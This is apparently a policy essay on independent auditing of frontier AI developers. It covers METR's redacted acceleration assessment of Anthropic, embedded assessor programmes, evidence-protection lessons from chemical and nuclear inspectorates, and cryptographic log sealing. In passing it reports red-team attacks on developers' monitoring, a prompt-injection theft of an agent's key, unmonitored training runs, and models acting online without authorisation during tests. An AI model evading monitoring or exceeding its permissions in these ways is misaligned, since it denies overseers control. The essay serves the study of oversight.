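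Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

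Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise. On the published terms that is correct, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. The narrow scope might still suit some questions, such as Transluce's review of test quality, but it is poorly suited to finding faults that nobody thought to put on the agenda, such as the missing monitoring.

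### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

The best-known evaluation of the autumn was separate from the embedded programmes. METR began it on 12 August, a month before Amodei and Altman made their promises, and finished on 29 October. It published the results on 5 November as an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work had started well before the embedded arrangement and was unconnected to it. What Anthropic removed from this assessment is therefore not evidence of how it will apply the October terms.

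METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

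METR's main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

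METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

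Inside access clearly improved METR's estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who could see only released models had much weaker evidence that progress had sped up.

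Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. A German translation of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

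Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said that it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It also said that its understanding had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in this conclusion. Readers could not examine the reasons for this forecast, which had serious implications, or for METR's doubts about it.

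METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. The redactions therefore did more damage than they would in the nine-day case, where "the monitoring was off from the third to the eleventh" would still be informative with everything around it redacted. An estimate drawn from many ambiguous clues is much less informative without them, because another expert might weigh the clues differently.

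McCandlish said Anthropic redacted the details of what drives the speedup because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

The safety reason for the redactions is serious. If a handful of methods doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing them would probably speed up everyone else. But every redaction that keeps a dangerous method from rivals also protects Anthropic's lead over them, and the company was two weeks from selling shares to the public. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the redactions were necessary for safety. An independent reviewer with access to the original could at least have told the public which ones served only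 the company.

### Two versions of the August report

On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the public report and a private version, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

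Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the wording of the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

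The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the company's doubt, and a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. If METR could have raised this only in private, the public would still have only the August wording. Because METR had the right to publish, it corrected the record within about three months, without exposing any of Anthropic's methods.

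In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. METR said the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR access for 11 weeks that summer and granted it the highest tier of access in October. An evaluator can therefore criticise a company's report and still get access, although criticising a company's argument is much milder than accusing its executives of breaking a promise.

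### A committee asks to see the rest

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business and technology committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White, head of Anthropic's UK office, declined to provide the unredacted assessment or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeated that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

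Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish, but it justifies refusing a confidential reading only if the committee might leak. That risk is real, but Anthropic could have proposed a reading room or a briefing by METR to reduce it. The letter cites the committee's duty to scrutinise AI but no power to compel an answer. The committee now had the same problem as independent evaluators, who, it had recently heard, lack guaranteed access (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

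### What the evaluators' knowledge changed

The request from Parliament is the clearest example of leverage in any of these arrangements, and it was possible because METR was free to say that material had been redacted. Otherwise, Byrne would have had no reason to ask for the missing pages. So far, the request has only led Anthropic to explain itself.

The terms of access also improved during the year. Companies that once approved certain METR reports before publication gave up that right for the pilot. Anthropic then gave up any veto for its highest tier and let METR dispute redactions in public. METR's requests probably helped. But the biggest concessions came after the Hugging Face breach and the White House Accord, and OpenAI presents its programme as supporting its commitments under the accord. These events look like stronger causes of the change than anything evaluators had found.

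Security testing is where private findings are most likely to have made a practical difference. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found a number of new weaknesses. A company has good reason to fix such weaknesses, since it wants its monitoring to work and the fixes rarely delay a product, but their discovery doesn't prove that they were fixed. The simplest proof would be for a different tester to repeat the attacks some months later and publish how many still succeed.

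Evidence that outside knowledge slowed anything down is much harder to find. Anthropic finished training two of its three unreleased models at about the time METR was studying the company's acceleration. On 30 November, Amodei said that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. METR's assessment may not have caused the delay, although it came less than four weeks earlier. Amodei had been calling for slower progress since 12 September, when METR was only a month into its work, and could have ordered the same delay without it. METR had also set out to measure speed, and had not identified a fault or asked the company to correct one.

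Anthropic's safety policy offers a harder test of evaluators' influence, because it contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not describe herself as one of the investigators, wrote that from her reading of the assessment and the policy, the company appeared to have already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands under its policy. If the company agrees with Cotra and accepts burdensome restrictions that it had not already planned, that would be good evidence that evaluators can change a developer's behavior on something that matters to it. If it disagrees, the argument will probably depend on the evidence it redacted.

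Outsiders could separate the effect of an evaluation from decisions a company had already made. Before the evaluators deliver their private findings, the company would list every safety change it plans for the next six months, with dates, and publish a hash of the list. Afterwards it would show the evaluators the list. If a change addresses one of their findings and wasn't on the list, they probably prompted it; if it was already listed, it was probably coming anyway. A company could cheat by omitting plans to look responsive, or by listing vague intentions so that it could deny the evaluators had influenced it. Evaluators with employee-like access could catch some of this by comparing the list with internal schedules and budgets.

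Checking the public wording is simpler and needs no new agreement about Anthropic's plans. METR could again compare the private and public versions of the company's next risk report. If the public version gives the central estimate and the doubts about it, METR's criticism in November will have had some effect.

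## Whether the body can keep material secret and intact

METR's embedded staff read Anthropic's secrets on laptops that Anthropic supplied, but an international body would probably keep its own archive of material from every developer it inspected. A single break-in could then expose the secrets of most of the industry.

The body must keep the evidence secret and intact, with no part lost or altered. If the nine days of logs leak, the developer suffers the loss that the body had been threatening, however well the developer behaves afterwards. If somebody edits the logs, or could have, the developer's lawyers will ask a court to disregard them. Storing a second copy in another city protects the logs from being lost in a fire, but makes them harder to keep secret because thieves could steal either copy.

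### Rules for chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial plants as well as military sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its inspectors see trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sorts confidential material into three classes by the harm a leak could do. A leak of "restricted" material would harm a state, a company or the convention. A leak of "protected" material could cause substantial damage, and a leak of "highly protected" material would cause serious damage. The top class can include samples, process diagrams and customer lists. The state that supplies information chooses its class, and if nobody has classified a sensitive item, inspectors treat it as highly protected.

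OPCW staff, whatever their rank, may read a file only if they need it for a defined task, and the organisation records who opened it and when. It gives a state at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gains access to that state's information. Copying a highly protected document normally requires a senior colleague's recorded consent, and each copy is numbered. An AI audit body could use a similar notice period to hear objections, for example to an inspector who had just left a rival developer. For urgent cases, it would have to clear a standing team in advance.

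The rules also limit what inspectors collect. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, they must remove as little confidential information from a facility as effective verification allows. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires facility agreements to specify which areas inspectors may enter and how confidential information will be kept on site. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only at one plant can stay locked up there. Equipment that may have picked up an unrelated secret during managed access can go to headquarters under a joint seal, and the state can send someone to watch the decontamination.

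Inspectors who learn an unrelated secret may not record it or pass it on, even within the team. In an AI inspection, that rule would protect a training method that inspectors happened to see while looking for monitoring records. But if the body's mandate covered only monitoring, the same rule could require them to ignore evidence of a different danger.

Samples have to stay unaltered as well as secret. Under the convention's verification rules, the inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, and at least two designated laboratories analyse any sample that leaves the site. A state that disputes a result can test its own portion, and if one laboratory made a mistake, its result would probably differ from the other's. Logs are easier to split than chemicals because digital copies are identical. The inspectors and the developer could each seal a full copy on the day of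 collection, and if either later altered its copy, the two would no longer match.

At the OPCW, a classification lasts indefinitely unless the state that supplied the information sets an end date. The organisation can release confidential material beyond itself and its member governments only if the state concerned consents or the members decide to release it. These terms suit correcting problems in private, but they would rule out the automatic release that makes a sealed file a credible threat. A body that wanted such a threat would have to set the release date when it first classified the logs.

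When a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. If the state and the organisation still disagree, they can go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of the Chemical Weapons Convention's five regions. The commission tries mediation first and can then issue non-binding recommendations. Two states in dispute with each other can agree to binding arbitration. A company whose secret has leaked cannot bring a case itself. AI developers would want that right, along with compensation, since a leaked training method could be worth more than the auditing body's entire budget.

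The Director-General also reports to members every year on how staff handled confidential material, including any losses and breaches. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), members considered the report for 2024 in November 2025.

### What got out anyway

These precautions did not prevent a leak from the OPCW's most disputed inquiry, into an attack that killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. The organisation concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Two months later, the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) recounts, an internal engineering assessment of two cylinders from the scene appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media. According to the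 assessment, it was more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, whereas the official account was consistent with their having fallen from the air.

The OPCW (2020) put its deputy head in charge of an inquiry into a leak, with two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 witnesses and found that two former officials had disclosed highly protected information to people who did not need to know it, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. The findings came out almost nine months after the leak, and the OPCW could do little to the two officials because they had already left. Its policy allows written censure, a ban on future employment and the loss of some financial entitlements. In serious cases, the Director-General can lift a former official's immunity from prosecution.

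Access records help identify who leaked a file, but they do not stop someone who thinks the organisation is hiding the truth from leaking it. The dissenting inspectors believed that their superiors had ignored their evidence. An AI audit body could weaken the motive to leak by letting inspectors attach a written dissent to a finding and have the independent reviewer read it.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement sets similar but shorter rules for nuclear inspections. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs, and it may share specific details only with its governing board and with staff who need them for safeguards work. A state can also have inspectors read especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

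In May 2025, the IAEA reported "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential documents belonging to the agency, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* notes that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the incident dated back several years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). In a formal reply, Iran called the content, tone and scope of the agency's report "highly objectionable".

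A developer already has its own logs, so it would have little reason to steal them from the auditing body. It would gain far more from learning the inspectors' questions or the name of the engineer who copied an email. The body therefore has to guard its working papers at least as closely as the evidence it collects.

The IAEA report that revealed the theft was confidential, but Reuters had seen it. The agency had sent it to its member states, and a document that dozens of governments receive rarely stays secret for long. An AI body could give its members its findings without the raw evidence.

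### How METR protects developers' secrets

METR sorts its information into six levels, from public to material that only one project team may see. The level appears at the start of channel and document names, so staff don't have to remember it. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its answers, and they keep their analysis code in a private copy that colleagues cannot open.

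New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms and bets on prediction markets. Even a truthful denial can reveal something. If an evaluator says it has no access to one company's new model but declines to comment on another's, listeners will guess that it has access to the second. Staff report slips in a dedicated channel, and METR logs them and reviews what went wrong.

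These measures were in place in February 2026. The next month, an attacker got in through a computer outside METR's systems, as METR (2026) later disclosed. A researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The control panel, which the researcher had built with AI, was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault disabled the login without warning and left the panel open to the internet for several days. The attacker found it, prompted one of the agents to reveal its key to a developer's public models, and used the key for three weeks to run about $600,000 worth of AI.

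METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use a lot of computing and produce spurious error messages. The developer had also given METR the credit for free, so there was no bill to show the extra use. Staff eventually realised that this use did not belong to any evaluation and traced it to the server. METR and its security consultant found that the attacker had taken only that key.

In May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried to log in with stolen credentials, and sent staff phishing messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out the extent of the attack.

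Around the same time, METR had unintentionally opened a route into one of its databases through its public transcript viewer. A bug in that route could have let an outsider read unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models but also held some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR had taken the route offline early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

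To the best of METR's knowledge, neither attacker reached unreleased models, their outputs or developers' business secrets. But in both cases, somebody outside METR found the weakness first. The March thief had access for three weeks despite being conspicuous, and a spy who copied one file and left would have been much harder to notice. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and begun to log more database activity. An international body would need at least these measures before it opened, because it would attract intelligence services as well as criminals.

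### Matching precautions to access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a task force on this problem. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on its three workshops and the advice of 39 experts, with support from Google. They identify seven security risks, from theft of the model to logins that still work after an evaluation has ended, and rate each one for different kinds of access. A rating of "high" means that the attack would be much harder without that access. The ratings for three of the risks are:

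| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to questions | Medium | Low | Medium |
| The model's internals, to read | High | High | Medium |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Test data and results | Not rated | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model as the greatest risk overall, because someone could use it to plant a hidden fault or remove the safeguards. They rate test results among the least risky things to share overall, but still "high" for accidental exposure, which nearly happened to METR in May. They call their ratings indicative, since these rest on expert judgement and a limited public record of incidents.

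To protect model weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure hardware and systems from which nobody can export files. Logins should expire automatically, and evaluators should pass a security assessment before getting access. They also want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms and standards and share incident reports. When they wrote, there was no international standard for outside access.

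The framework does not cover government regulators, and it mostly treats evaluators as a way for thieves to reach a developer. Its list of risks omits tampering with evidence an evaluator has already collected. An auditing body would have to add that risk, because the developer has the most to gain from such tampering.

An evaluator's systems can also let a model reach the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the models in the three break-ins the company reported in July got online because a third-party test environment was misconfigured. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A body that ran such models itself would need to contain them as well as protect them from theft.

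### Proving that logs have not changed

An auditing body can protect the integrity of logs it has never read if the developer deposits a hash of them, as described earlier. Cryptographers call this hash a commitment.

In a toy version of the arithmetic, a log records how many hours the monitoring ran on each of four days: 24, 24, 0 and 0. The developer starts with a total of zero. For each day, it multiplies the total by 31, adds that day's hours, divides by 997 and keeps only the remainder. The totals are 24, 768, 877 and 268, so the developer deposits 268 today.

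A month later, an executive changes the third day's entry from 0 to 24. The body then asks for the full log and repeats the calculation. This time the totals are 24, 768, 901 and 15. The original log would have produced 268, the digest on file, so the body knows that someone has changed the log.

A forger could beat the toy version because it has only 997 possible digests, so some false log will also produce 268. SHA-256, a widely used standard, has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, and nobody has published a way to find two files that share one. The developer should also mix a long random number into the log before computing the digest. Otherwise, an outsider who had the digest could discover the log's contents by guessing. A log that records only "on" or "off" for each of nine days has 512 possible versions, and a computer could try them all almost instantly.

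A match proves that the log is the one the developer deposited, but not that it was complete or true. The developer may have left the nine-day run out from the start, or the software may have recorded "monitoring on" when no monitoring was running. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined in the Hugging Face inquiry were spoofed, and a digest of a spoofed transcript would still match it.

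The body can make it harder to leave entries out of the logs by requiring numbered entries and a new digest every hour. A developer would then have to decide almost immediately whether to hide something, before it knew whether anyone would ask about it. Inspectors can also compare the logs with independent records, such as a data centre's power use. A large run that consumed electricity for nine days and left no entries would stand out. False entries are harder to catch, so inspectors would have to test the logging software, for example by switching the monitoring off briefly and checking what the software records.

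Digests can also limit what a court needs to see. If the developer computes a digest for each log entry, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs until one remains, it can later prove that a single entry belongs to the log. For a log of a million entries, the proof would reveal only that entry and about 20 digests. A judge could confirm that the monitoring was off on the third day without reading any of the model's hacking instructions.

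Hash functions do not stay secure for ever. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same digest under SHA-1, an older standard. A body that seals files for decades should compute new digests with a newer function while the old one is still secure.

### Reading evidence without taking it away

The simplest way for an audit body to hold less confidential material is to read the evidence at the developer's offices and leave it there. Reading rooms of this kind can already be used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes working at OpenAI for a total of six days. The IAEA's rule on design information and the OPCW's locked files apply the same idea.

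A developer that hosts a reading room controls the computers in it, so it can see what inspectors search for unless a rule forbids it to look. If the inspectors have no legal right of entry, the developer also decides whether they can return. Inspectors should compute a cryptographic digest of everything they read and take the digests with them. If a court later asks the developer for the originals, the inspectors can then use the digests to detect any edits.

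The confidential computing that the UN board described relies on processors that set aside a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypt its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Once the developer and the body have approved the test program, the chip signs a statement that identifies the program it has loaded. After both sides check that signature, the developer sends in the encrypted model, the body sends in its encrypted questions, and only the score comes out.

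Cloud companies already sell access to such machines, and Nvidia has offered the feature on its AI chips since the H100. The machines protect data well from a curious administrator, but less well from an owner with the tools to tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. The researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD machines and could also undermine Nvidia's signed statements.

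Whoever houses the machine could attempt this kind of attack. A developer might do it to fake a good score, and a spy at the auditing body might do it to steal the model. In 2026, the hardware is good enough for parties who trust each other not to open the machine, or who guard it together. The UN board doubted that it would withstand every state, and that still seems right. An enclave also runs only the checks it was programmed to run. It could count the hours that went unmonitored, but it would not turn up an email about who had ordered the run.

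Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. A developer runs a calculation on secret data and produces a short proof that it did so correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data. For the monitoring rule, the developer could prove that the log behind its deposited digest has an entry for every hour and that every entry reads "on". If the log had a nine-day gap, the developer could not produce a valid proof. Proofs of simple statements like this are practical today, but like the digest, they don't show that the entries are true.

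Proofs about what a large model did are much less advanced. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a test in which an agent called the model 1,000 times would take about ten days, and frontier models are far larger. Researchers are making these proofs faster, but an auditing body that opened in 2026 could not plan its model tests around them. It could use proofs about logs and computing records.

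### Who could destroy the evidence

If the originals stay with the developer under seal, the body has little to leak, but the developer can destroy them. The IAEA faced a similar risk in Iran. When Iran cut back inspections in February 2021, the agency's cameras kept running at several sites, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. That June, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the cameras. When Iran later showed inspectors what remained of the camera, its recording was missing.

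Iran eventually removed all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the nuclear deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and uranium stockpile. It could no longer connect its earlier counts to what Iran currently had. A digest of the Karaj recording would have revealed any editing but could not have restored the recording.

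A seal can reveal tampering but can't prevent it. A developer gains by destroying sealed logs whenever the penalty for a broken seal is smaller than the loss it would suffer if the logs were read. In the worked example, even the largest European fine would be too small. The body could remove that incentive by treating missing logs as proof of the worst violation they could plausibly have recorded. To avoid punishing honest developers for a fire or a failed disk, it would have to require a second sealed copy at another site. At least one copy should be on write-once media kept offline, since a developer's own AI agents may also have a reason to change the record.

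Storing evidence centrally removes it from the developer's control but exposes it to the body's staff, hackers and the government of the country where the archive is located. Treaties usually make the archives of international organisations inviolable, so the police may not search them. The UN's experience in Iraq suggests that this legal protection would not stop an intelligence service or an inspector secretly working for one.

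As a middle course, the body could store an encrypted copy of the logs and give one share of the key to each of five custodians in different countries. Any three shares could rebuild the key, but two would reveal nothing. If each custodian has a 5 percent chance of losing its share and a 5 percent chance of having it stolen, and these events are independent, the chance that at least three shares are lost is about 0.1 percent, as is the chance that at least three are stolen. With a single custodian, each risk would be 5 percent. The custodians would have to agree in advance to open a file for a judge, or the body could repeat the failure that halted the Lubanga trial. The body would also need a second archive, because splitting the key does not protect the data from being deleted.

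Where material is kept should depend on what it is. Model weights should stay with the developer. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protecting them from the most capable states would require much more investment over several years. A new international body is unlikely to achieve that level of security before the developers do. Transcripts that contain working attacks should also stay on the developer's site, but the body should hold a digest of them, and a second sealed copy should be kept beyond the developer's control.

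The body should hold the monitoring logs itself, encrypted, because they are small and mostly harmless to the public. Interviews and whistleblowers' documents should never be stored where the developer can reach them. The body would have to accept the risk of keeping those on its own systems, so it should store witnesses' names separately from what they said.

### A test the archive could fail

A security certificate is weak evidence that an organisation keeps material safe. METR had one before the March theft, but it was of a type that assesses how controls are designed at a given moment, not whether staff follow them over time. The controls also did not cover the researcher's personal server.

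Before accepting any real evidence, the body could fill its archive with invented files and invite two teams to attack it. One, an outside team with the skills and budget of a capable intelligence service, would try to steal highly protected files. The other would start with an ordinary employee's login and try to change, delete and add records. Neither team would report to the body's security office, and the staff on duty would not know the dates of the attacks.

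To pass, the body should lose none of the highly protected files and notice each intrusion within a day. To test integrity, the second team could alter 60 randomly chosen records. If the body found all 60 changes, it could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 95 percent of similar ones. It should also restore another 60 records from its backups, because detecting a deletion does not recover the evidence.

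Neither exercise would show whether the logs were complete when they arrived. To test that, inspectors would need a developer's help to start 60 harmless model runs with monitoring off, without telling the team that keeps the logs. They would then check how many of the runs appeared in the records covered by the deposited digests, and whether the entries correctly showed that monitoring was off.

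Secret copying is the hardest failure to detect because the original stays in place. The body could give each government and each group of staff a decoy report containing a different invented codename. If a codename then appeared in a newspaper or a diplomat's question, the body would know which version had leaked. A spy service that read the decoy and said nothing would go undetected, as Iran apparently did for years.

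The body should repeat the attacks every year with new teams and, after repairing the faults, publish how many attacks succeeded. If it fails the theft test, it should return to reading rooms and digests until it passes.

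## Who works for the body and who pays for it

Decoys, digests and split keys protect an archive from outsiders and from staff who exceed their access, but they do little to stop an inspector who is entitled to open the file and has a second loyalty. An inspector who answers to a government may copy the nine days of logs for it. One who hopes to work for the developer may warn it what the team will look at next, or describe nine days without monitoring as a brief technical lapse. Where inspectors come from and who pays them therefore affect both whether evidence stays secret and whether anyone uses it.

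### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few employees of its own. Governments lent it chemists, missile engineers and intelligence analysts, and usually kept paying them. This arrangement quickly gave UNSCOM people who had worked on such weapons, few of whom the UN could have hired itself. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 their questions led Iraq to admit that it had run a biological weapons programme.

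UNSCOM's lent staff would return to careers at home, and some came from intelligence services. From 1996, inspectors secretly recorded Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons, and relied on a few governments to help interpret the recordings. In early 1999, American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. US intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the relay system for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, apparently without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

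The officials said the aim was to find concealed weapons. But the units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and American and British air strikes in December 1998 hit those units as well as suspected weapons sites. It is not publicly known how much of the targeting drew on the inspections. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back. Iraq had stopped cooperating months before the newspaper reports, so they can't have caused that break, but they made it very hard for anyone on the Security Council to argue for UNSCOM's return.

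A year later the Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. Its funding was 0.8 percent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, so Iraq paid for the inspections but could not choose the inspectors. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but did not want UNMOVIC to give them any in return.

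The change made the new inspectors more credible to everyone except Iraq, which admitted them in November 2002 because it faced an invasion. Within six weeks Saddam Hussein accused them of spying. But Blix could tell the Security Council that the roughly 100 inspectors in Iraq reported only to the UN, and that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of their visits in advance. UNMOVIC reported unanswered questions but no proof of active weapons programmes, and after the invasion an American-led search found no stockpiles.

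The loss of expertise is harder to judge. Former UNSCOM inspectors complained that their successors at UNMOVIC knew less about weapons, and some people with years of experience of Iraqi sites and officials did not move to the new body. Vetting may have suffered too, since the UN acknowledged that it had hired one American inspector without a background check. Even so, UNMOVIC identified a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, had an outside panel of specialists confirm the finding, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. It had less than four months in Iraq before the war, too short a time to show how well it would have handled a determined effort to hide something.

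An AI auditing body could copy the missile panel. Its own employees would hold the nine days of logs. It would borrow specialists to answer a single question, such as whether the model could have left the network without a trace, and show them only what they needed to answer it.

### The list KPMG wanted

The UNSCOM inspectors' second loyalty was to governments. In the leak from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, it was to a future employer.

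In 2014, PCAOB inspectors found serious faults in about half of the KPMG audits they checked. In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who took confidential inspection material with him and told his new superiors which audits the regulator planned to check that year. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB official, followed him to KPMG a few months later. Jeffrey Wada, who had been passed over for promotion at the PCAOB, stayed there but hoped for a job at KPMG. He gave Holder the inspection lists for 2016 and 2017.

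KPMG staff used the 2016 list to recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. In the deterrence condition, p was now close to zero for any audit not on the list, and KPMG could fix the paperwork for the rest. The scheme ended in February 2017 because a KPMG partner who was warned of a coming inspection reported it.

KPMG dismissed the people involved, and in January 2018 prosecutors charged six people. In 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, one of KPMG's most senior audit partners, of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Holder pleaded guilty and got eight months. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams, and had to hire a consultant to review its ethics controls. The PCAOB said it had tightened its own controls.

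The fraud convictions of Middendorf and Wada were overturned because of a ruling in another case. Wire fraud requires the theft of property, and in December 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held, in a case about leaked plans for Medicare payments, that a regulator's confidential plans are not property in that sense. The law that punishes federal officials for disclosing trade secrets would probably not have applied, because Congress set up the PCAOB as a private corporation whose staff are not federal employees. An international body's staff would not be federal employees either, so governments that wanted to criminalise leaks would have to write an offence that named the body, covered its inspection plans and applied to the company that received them.

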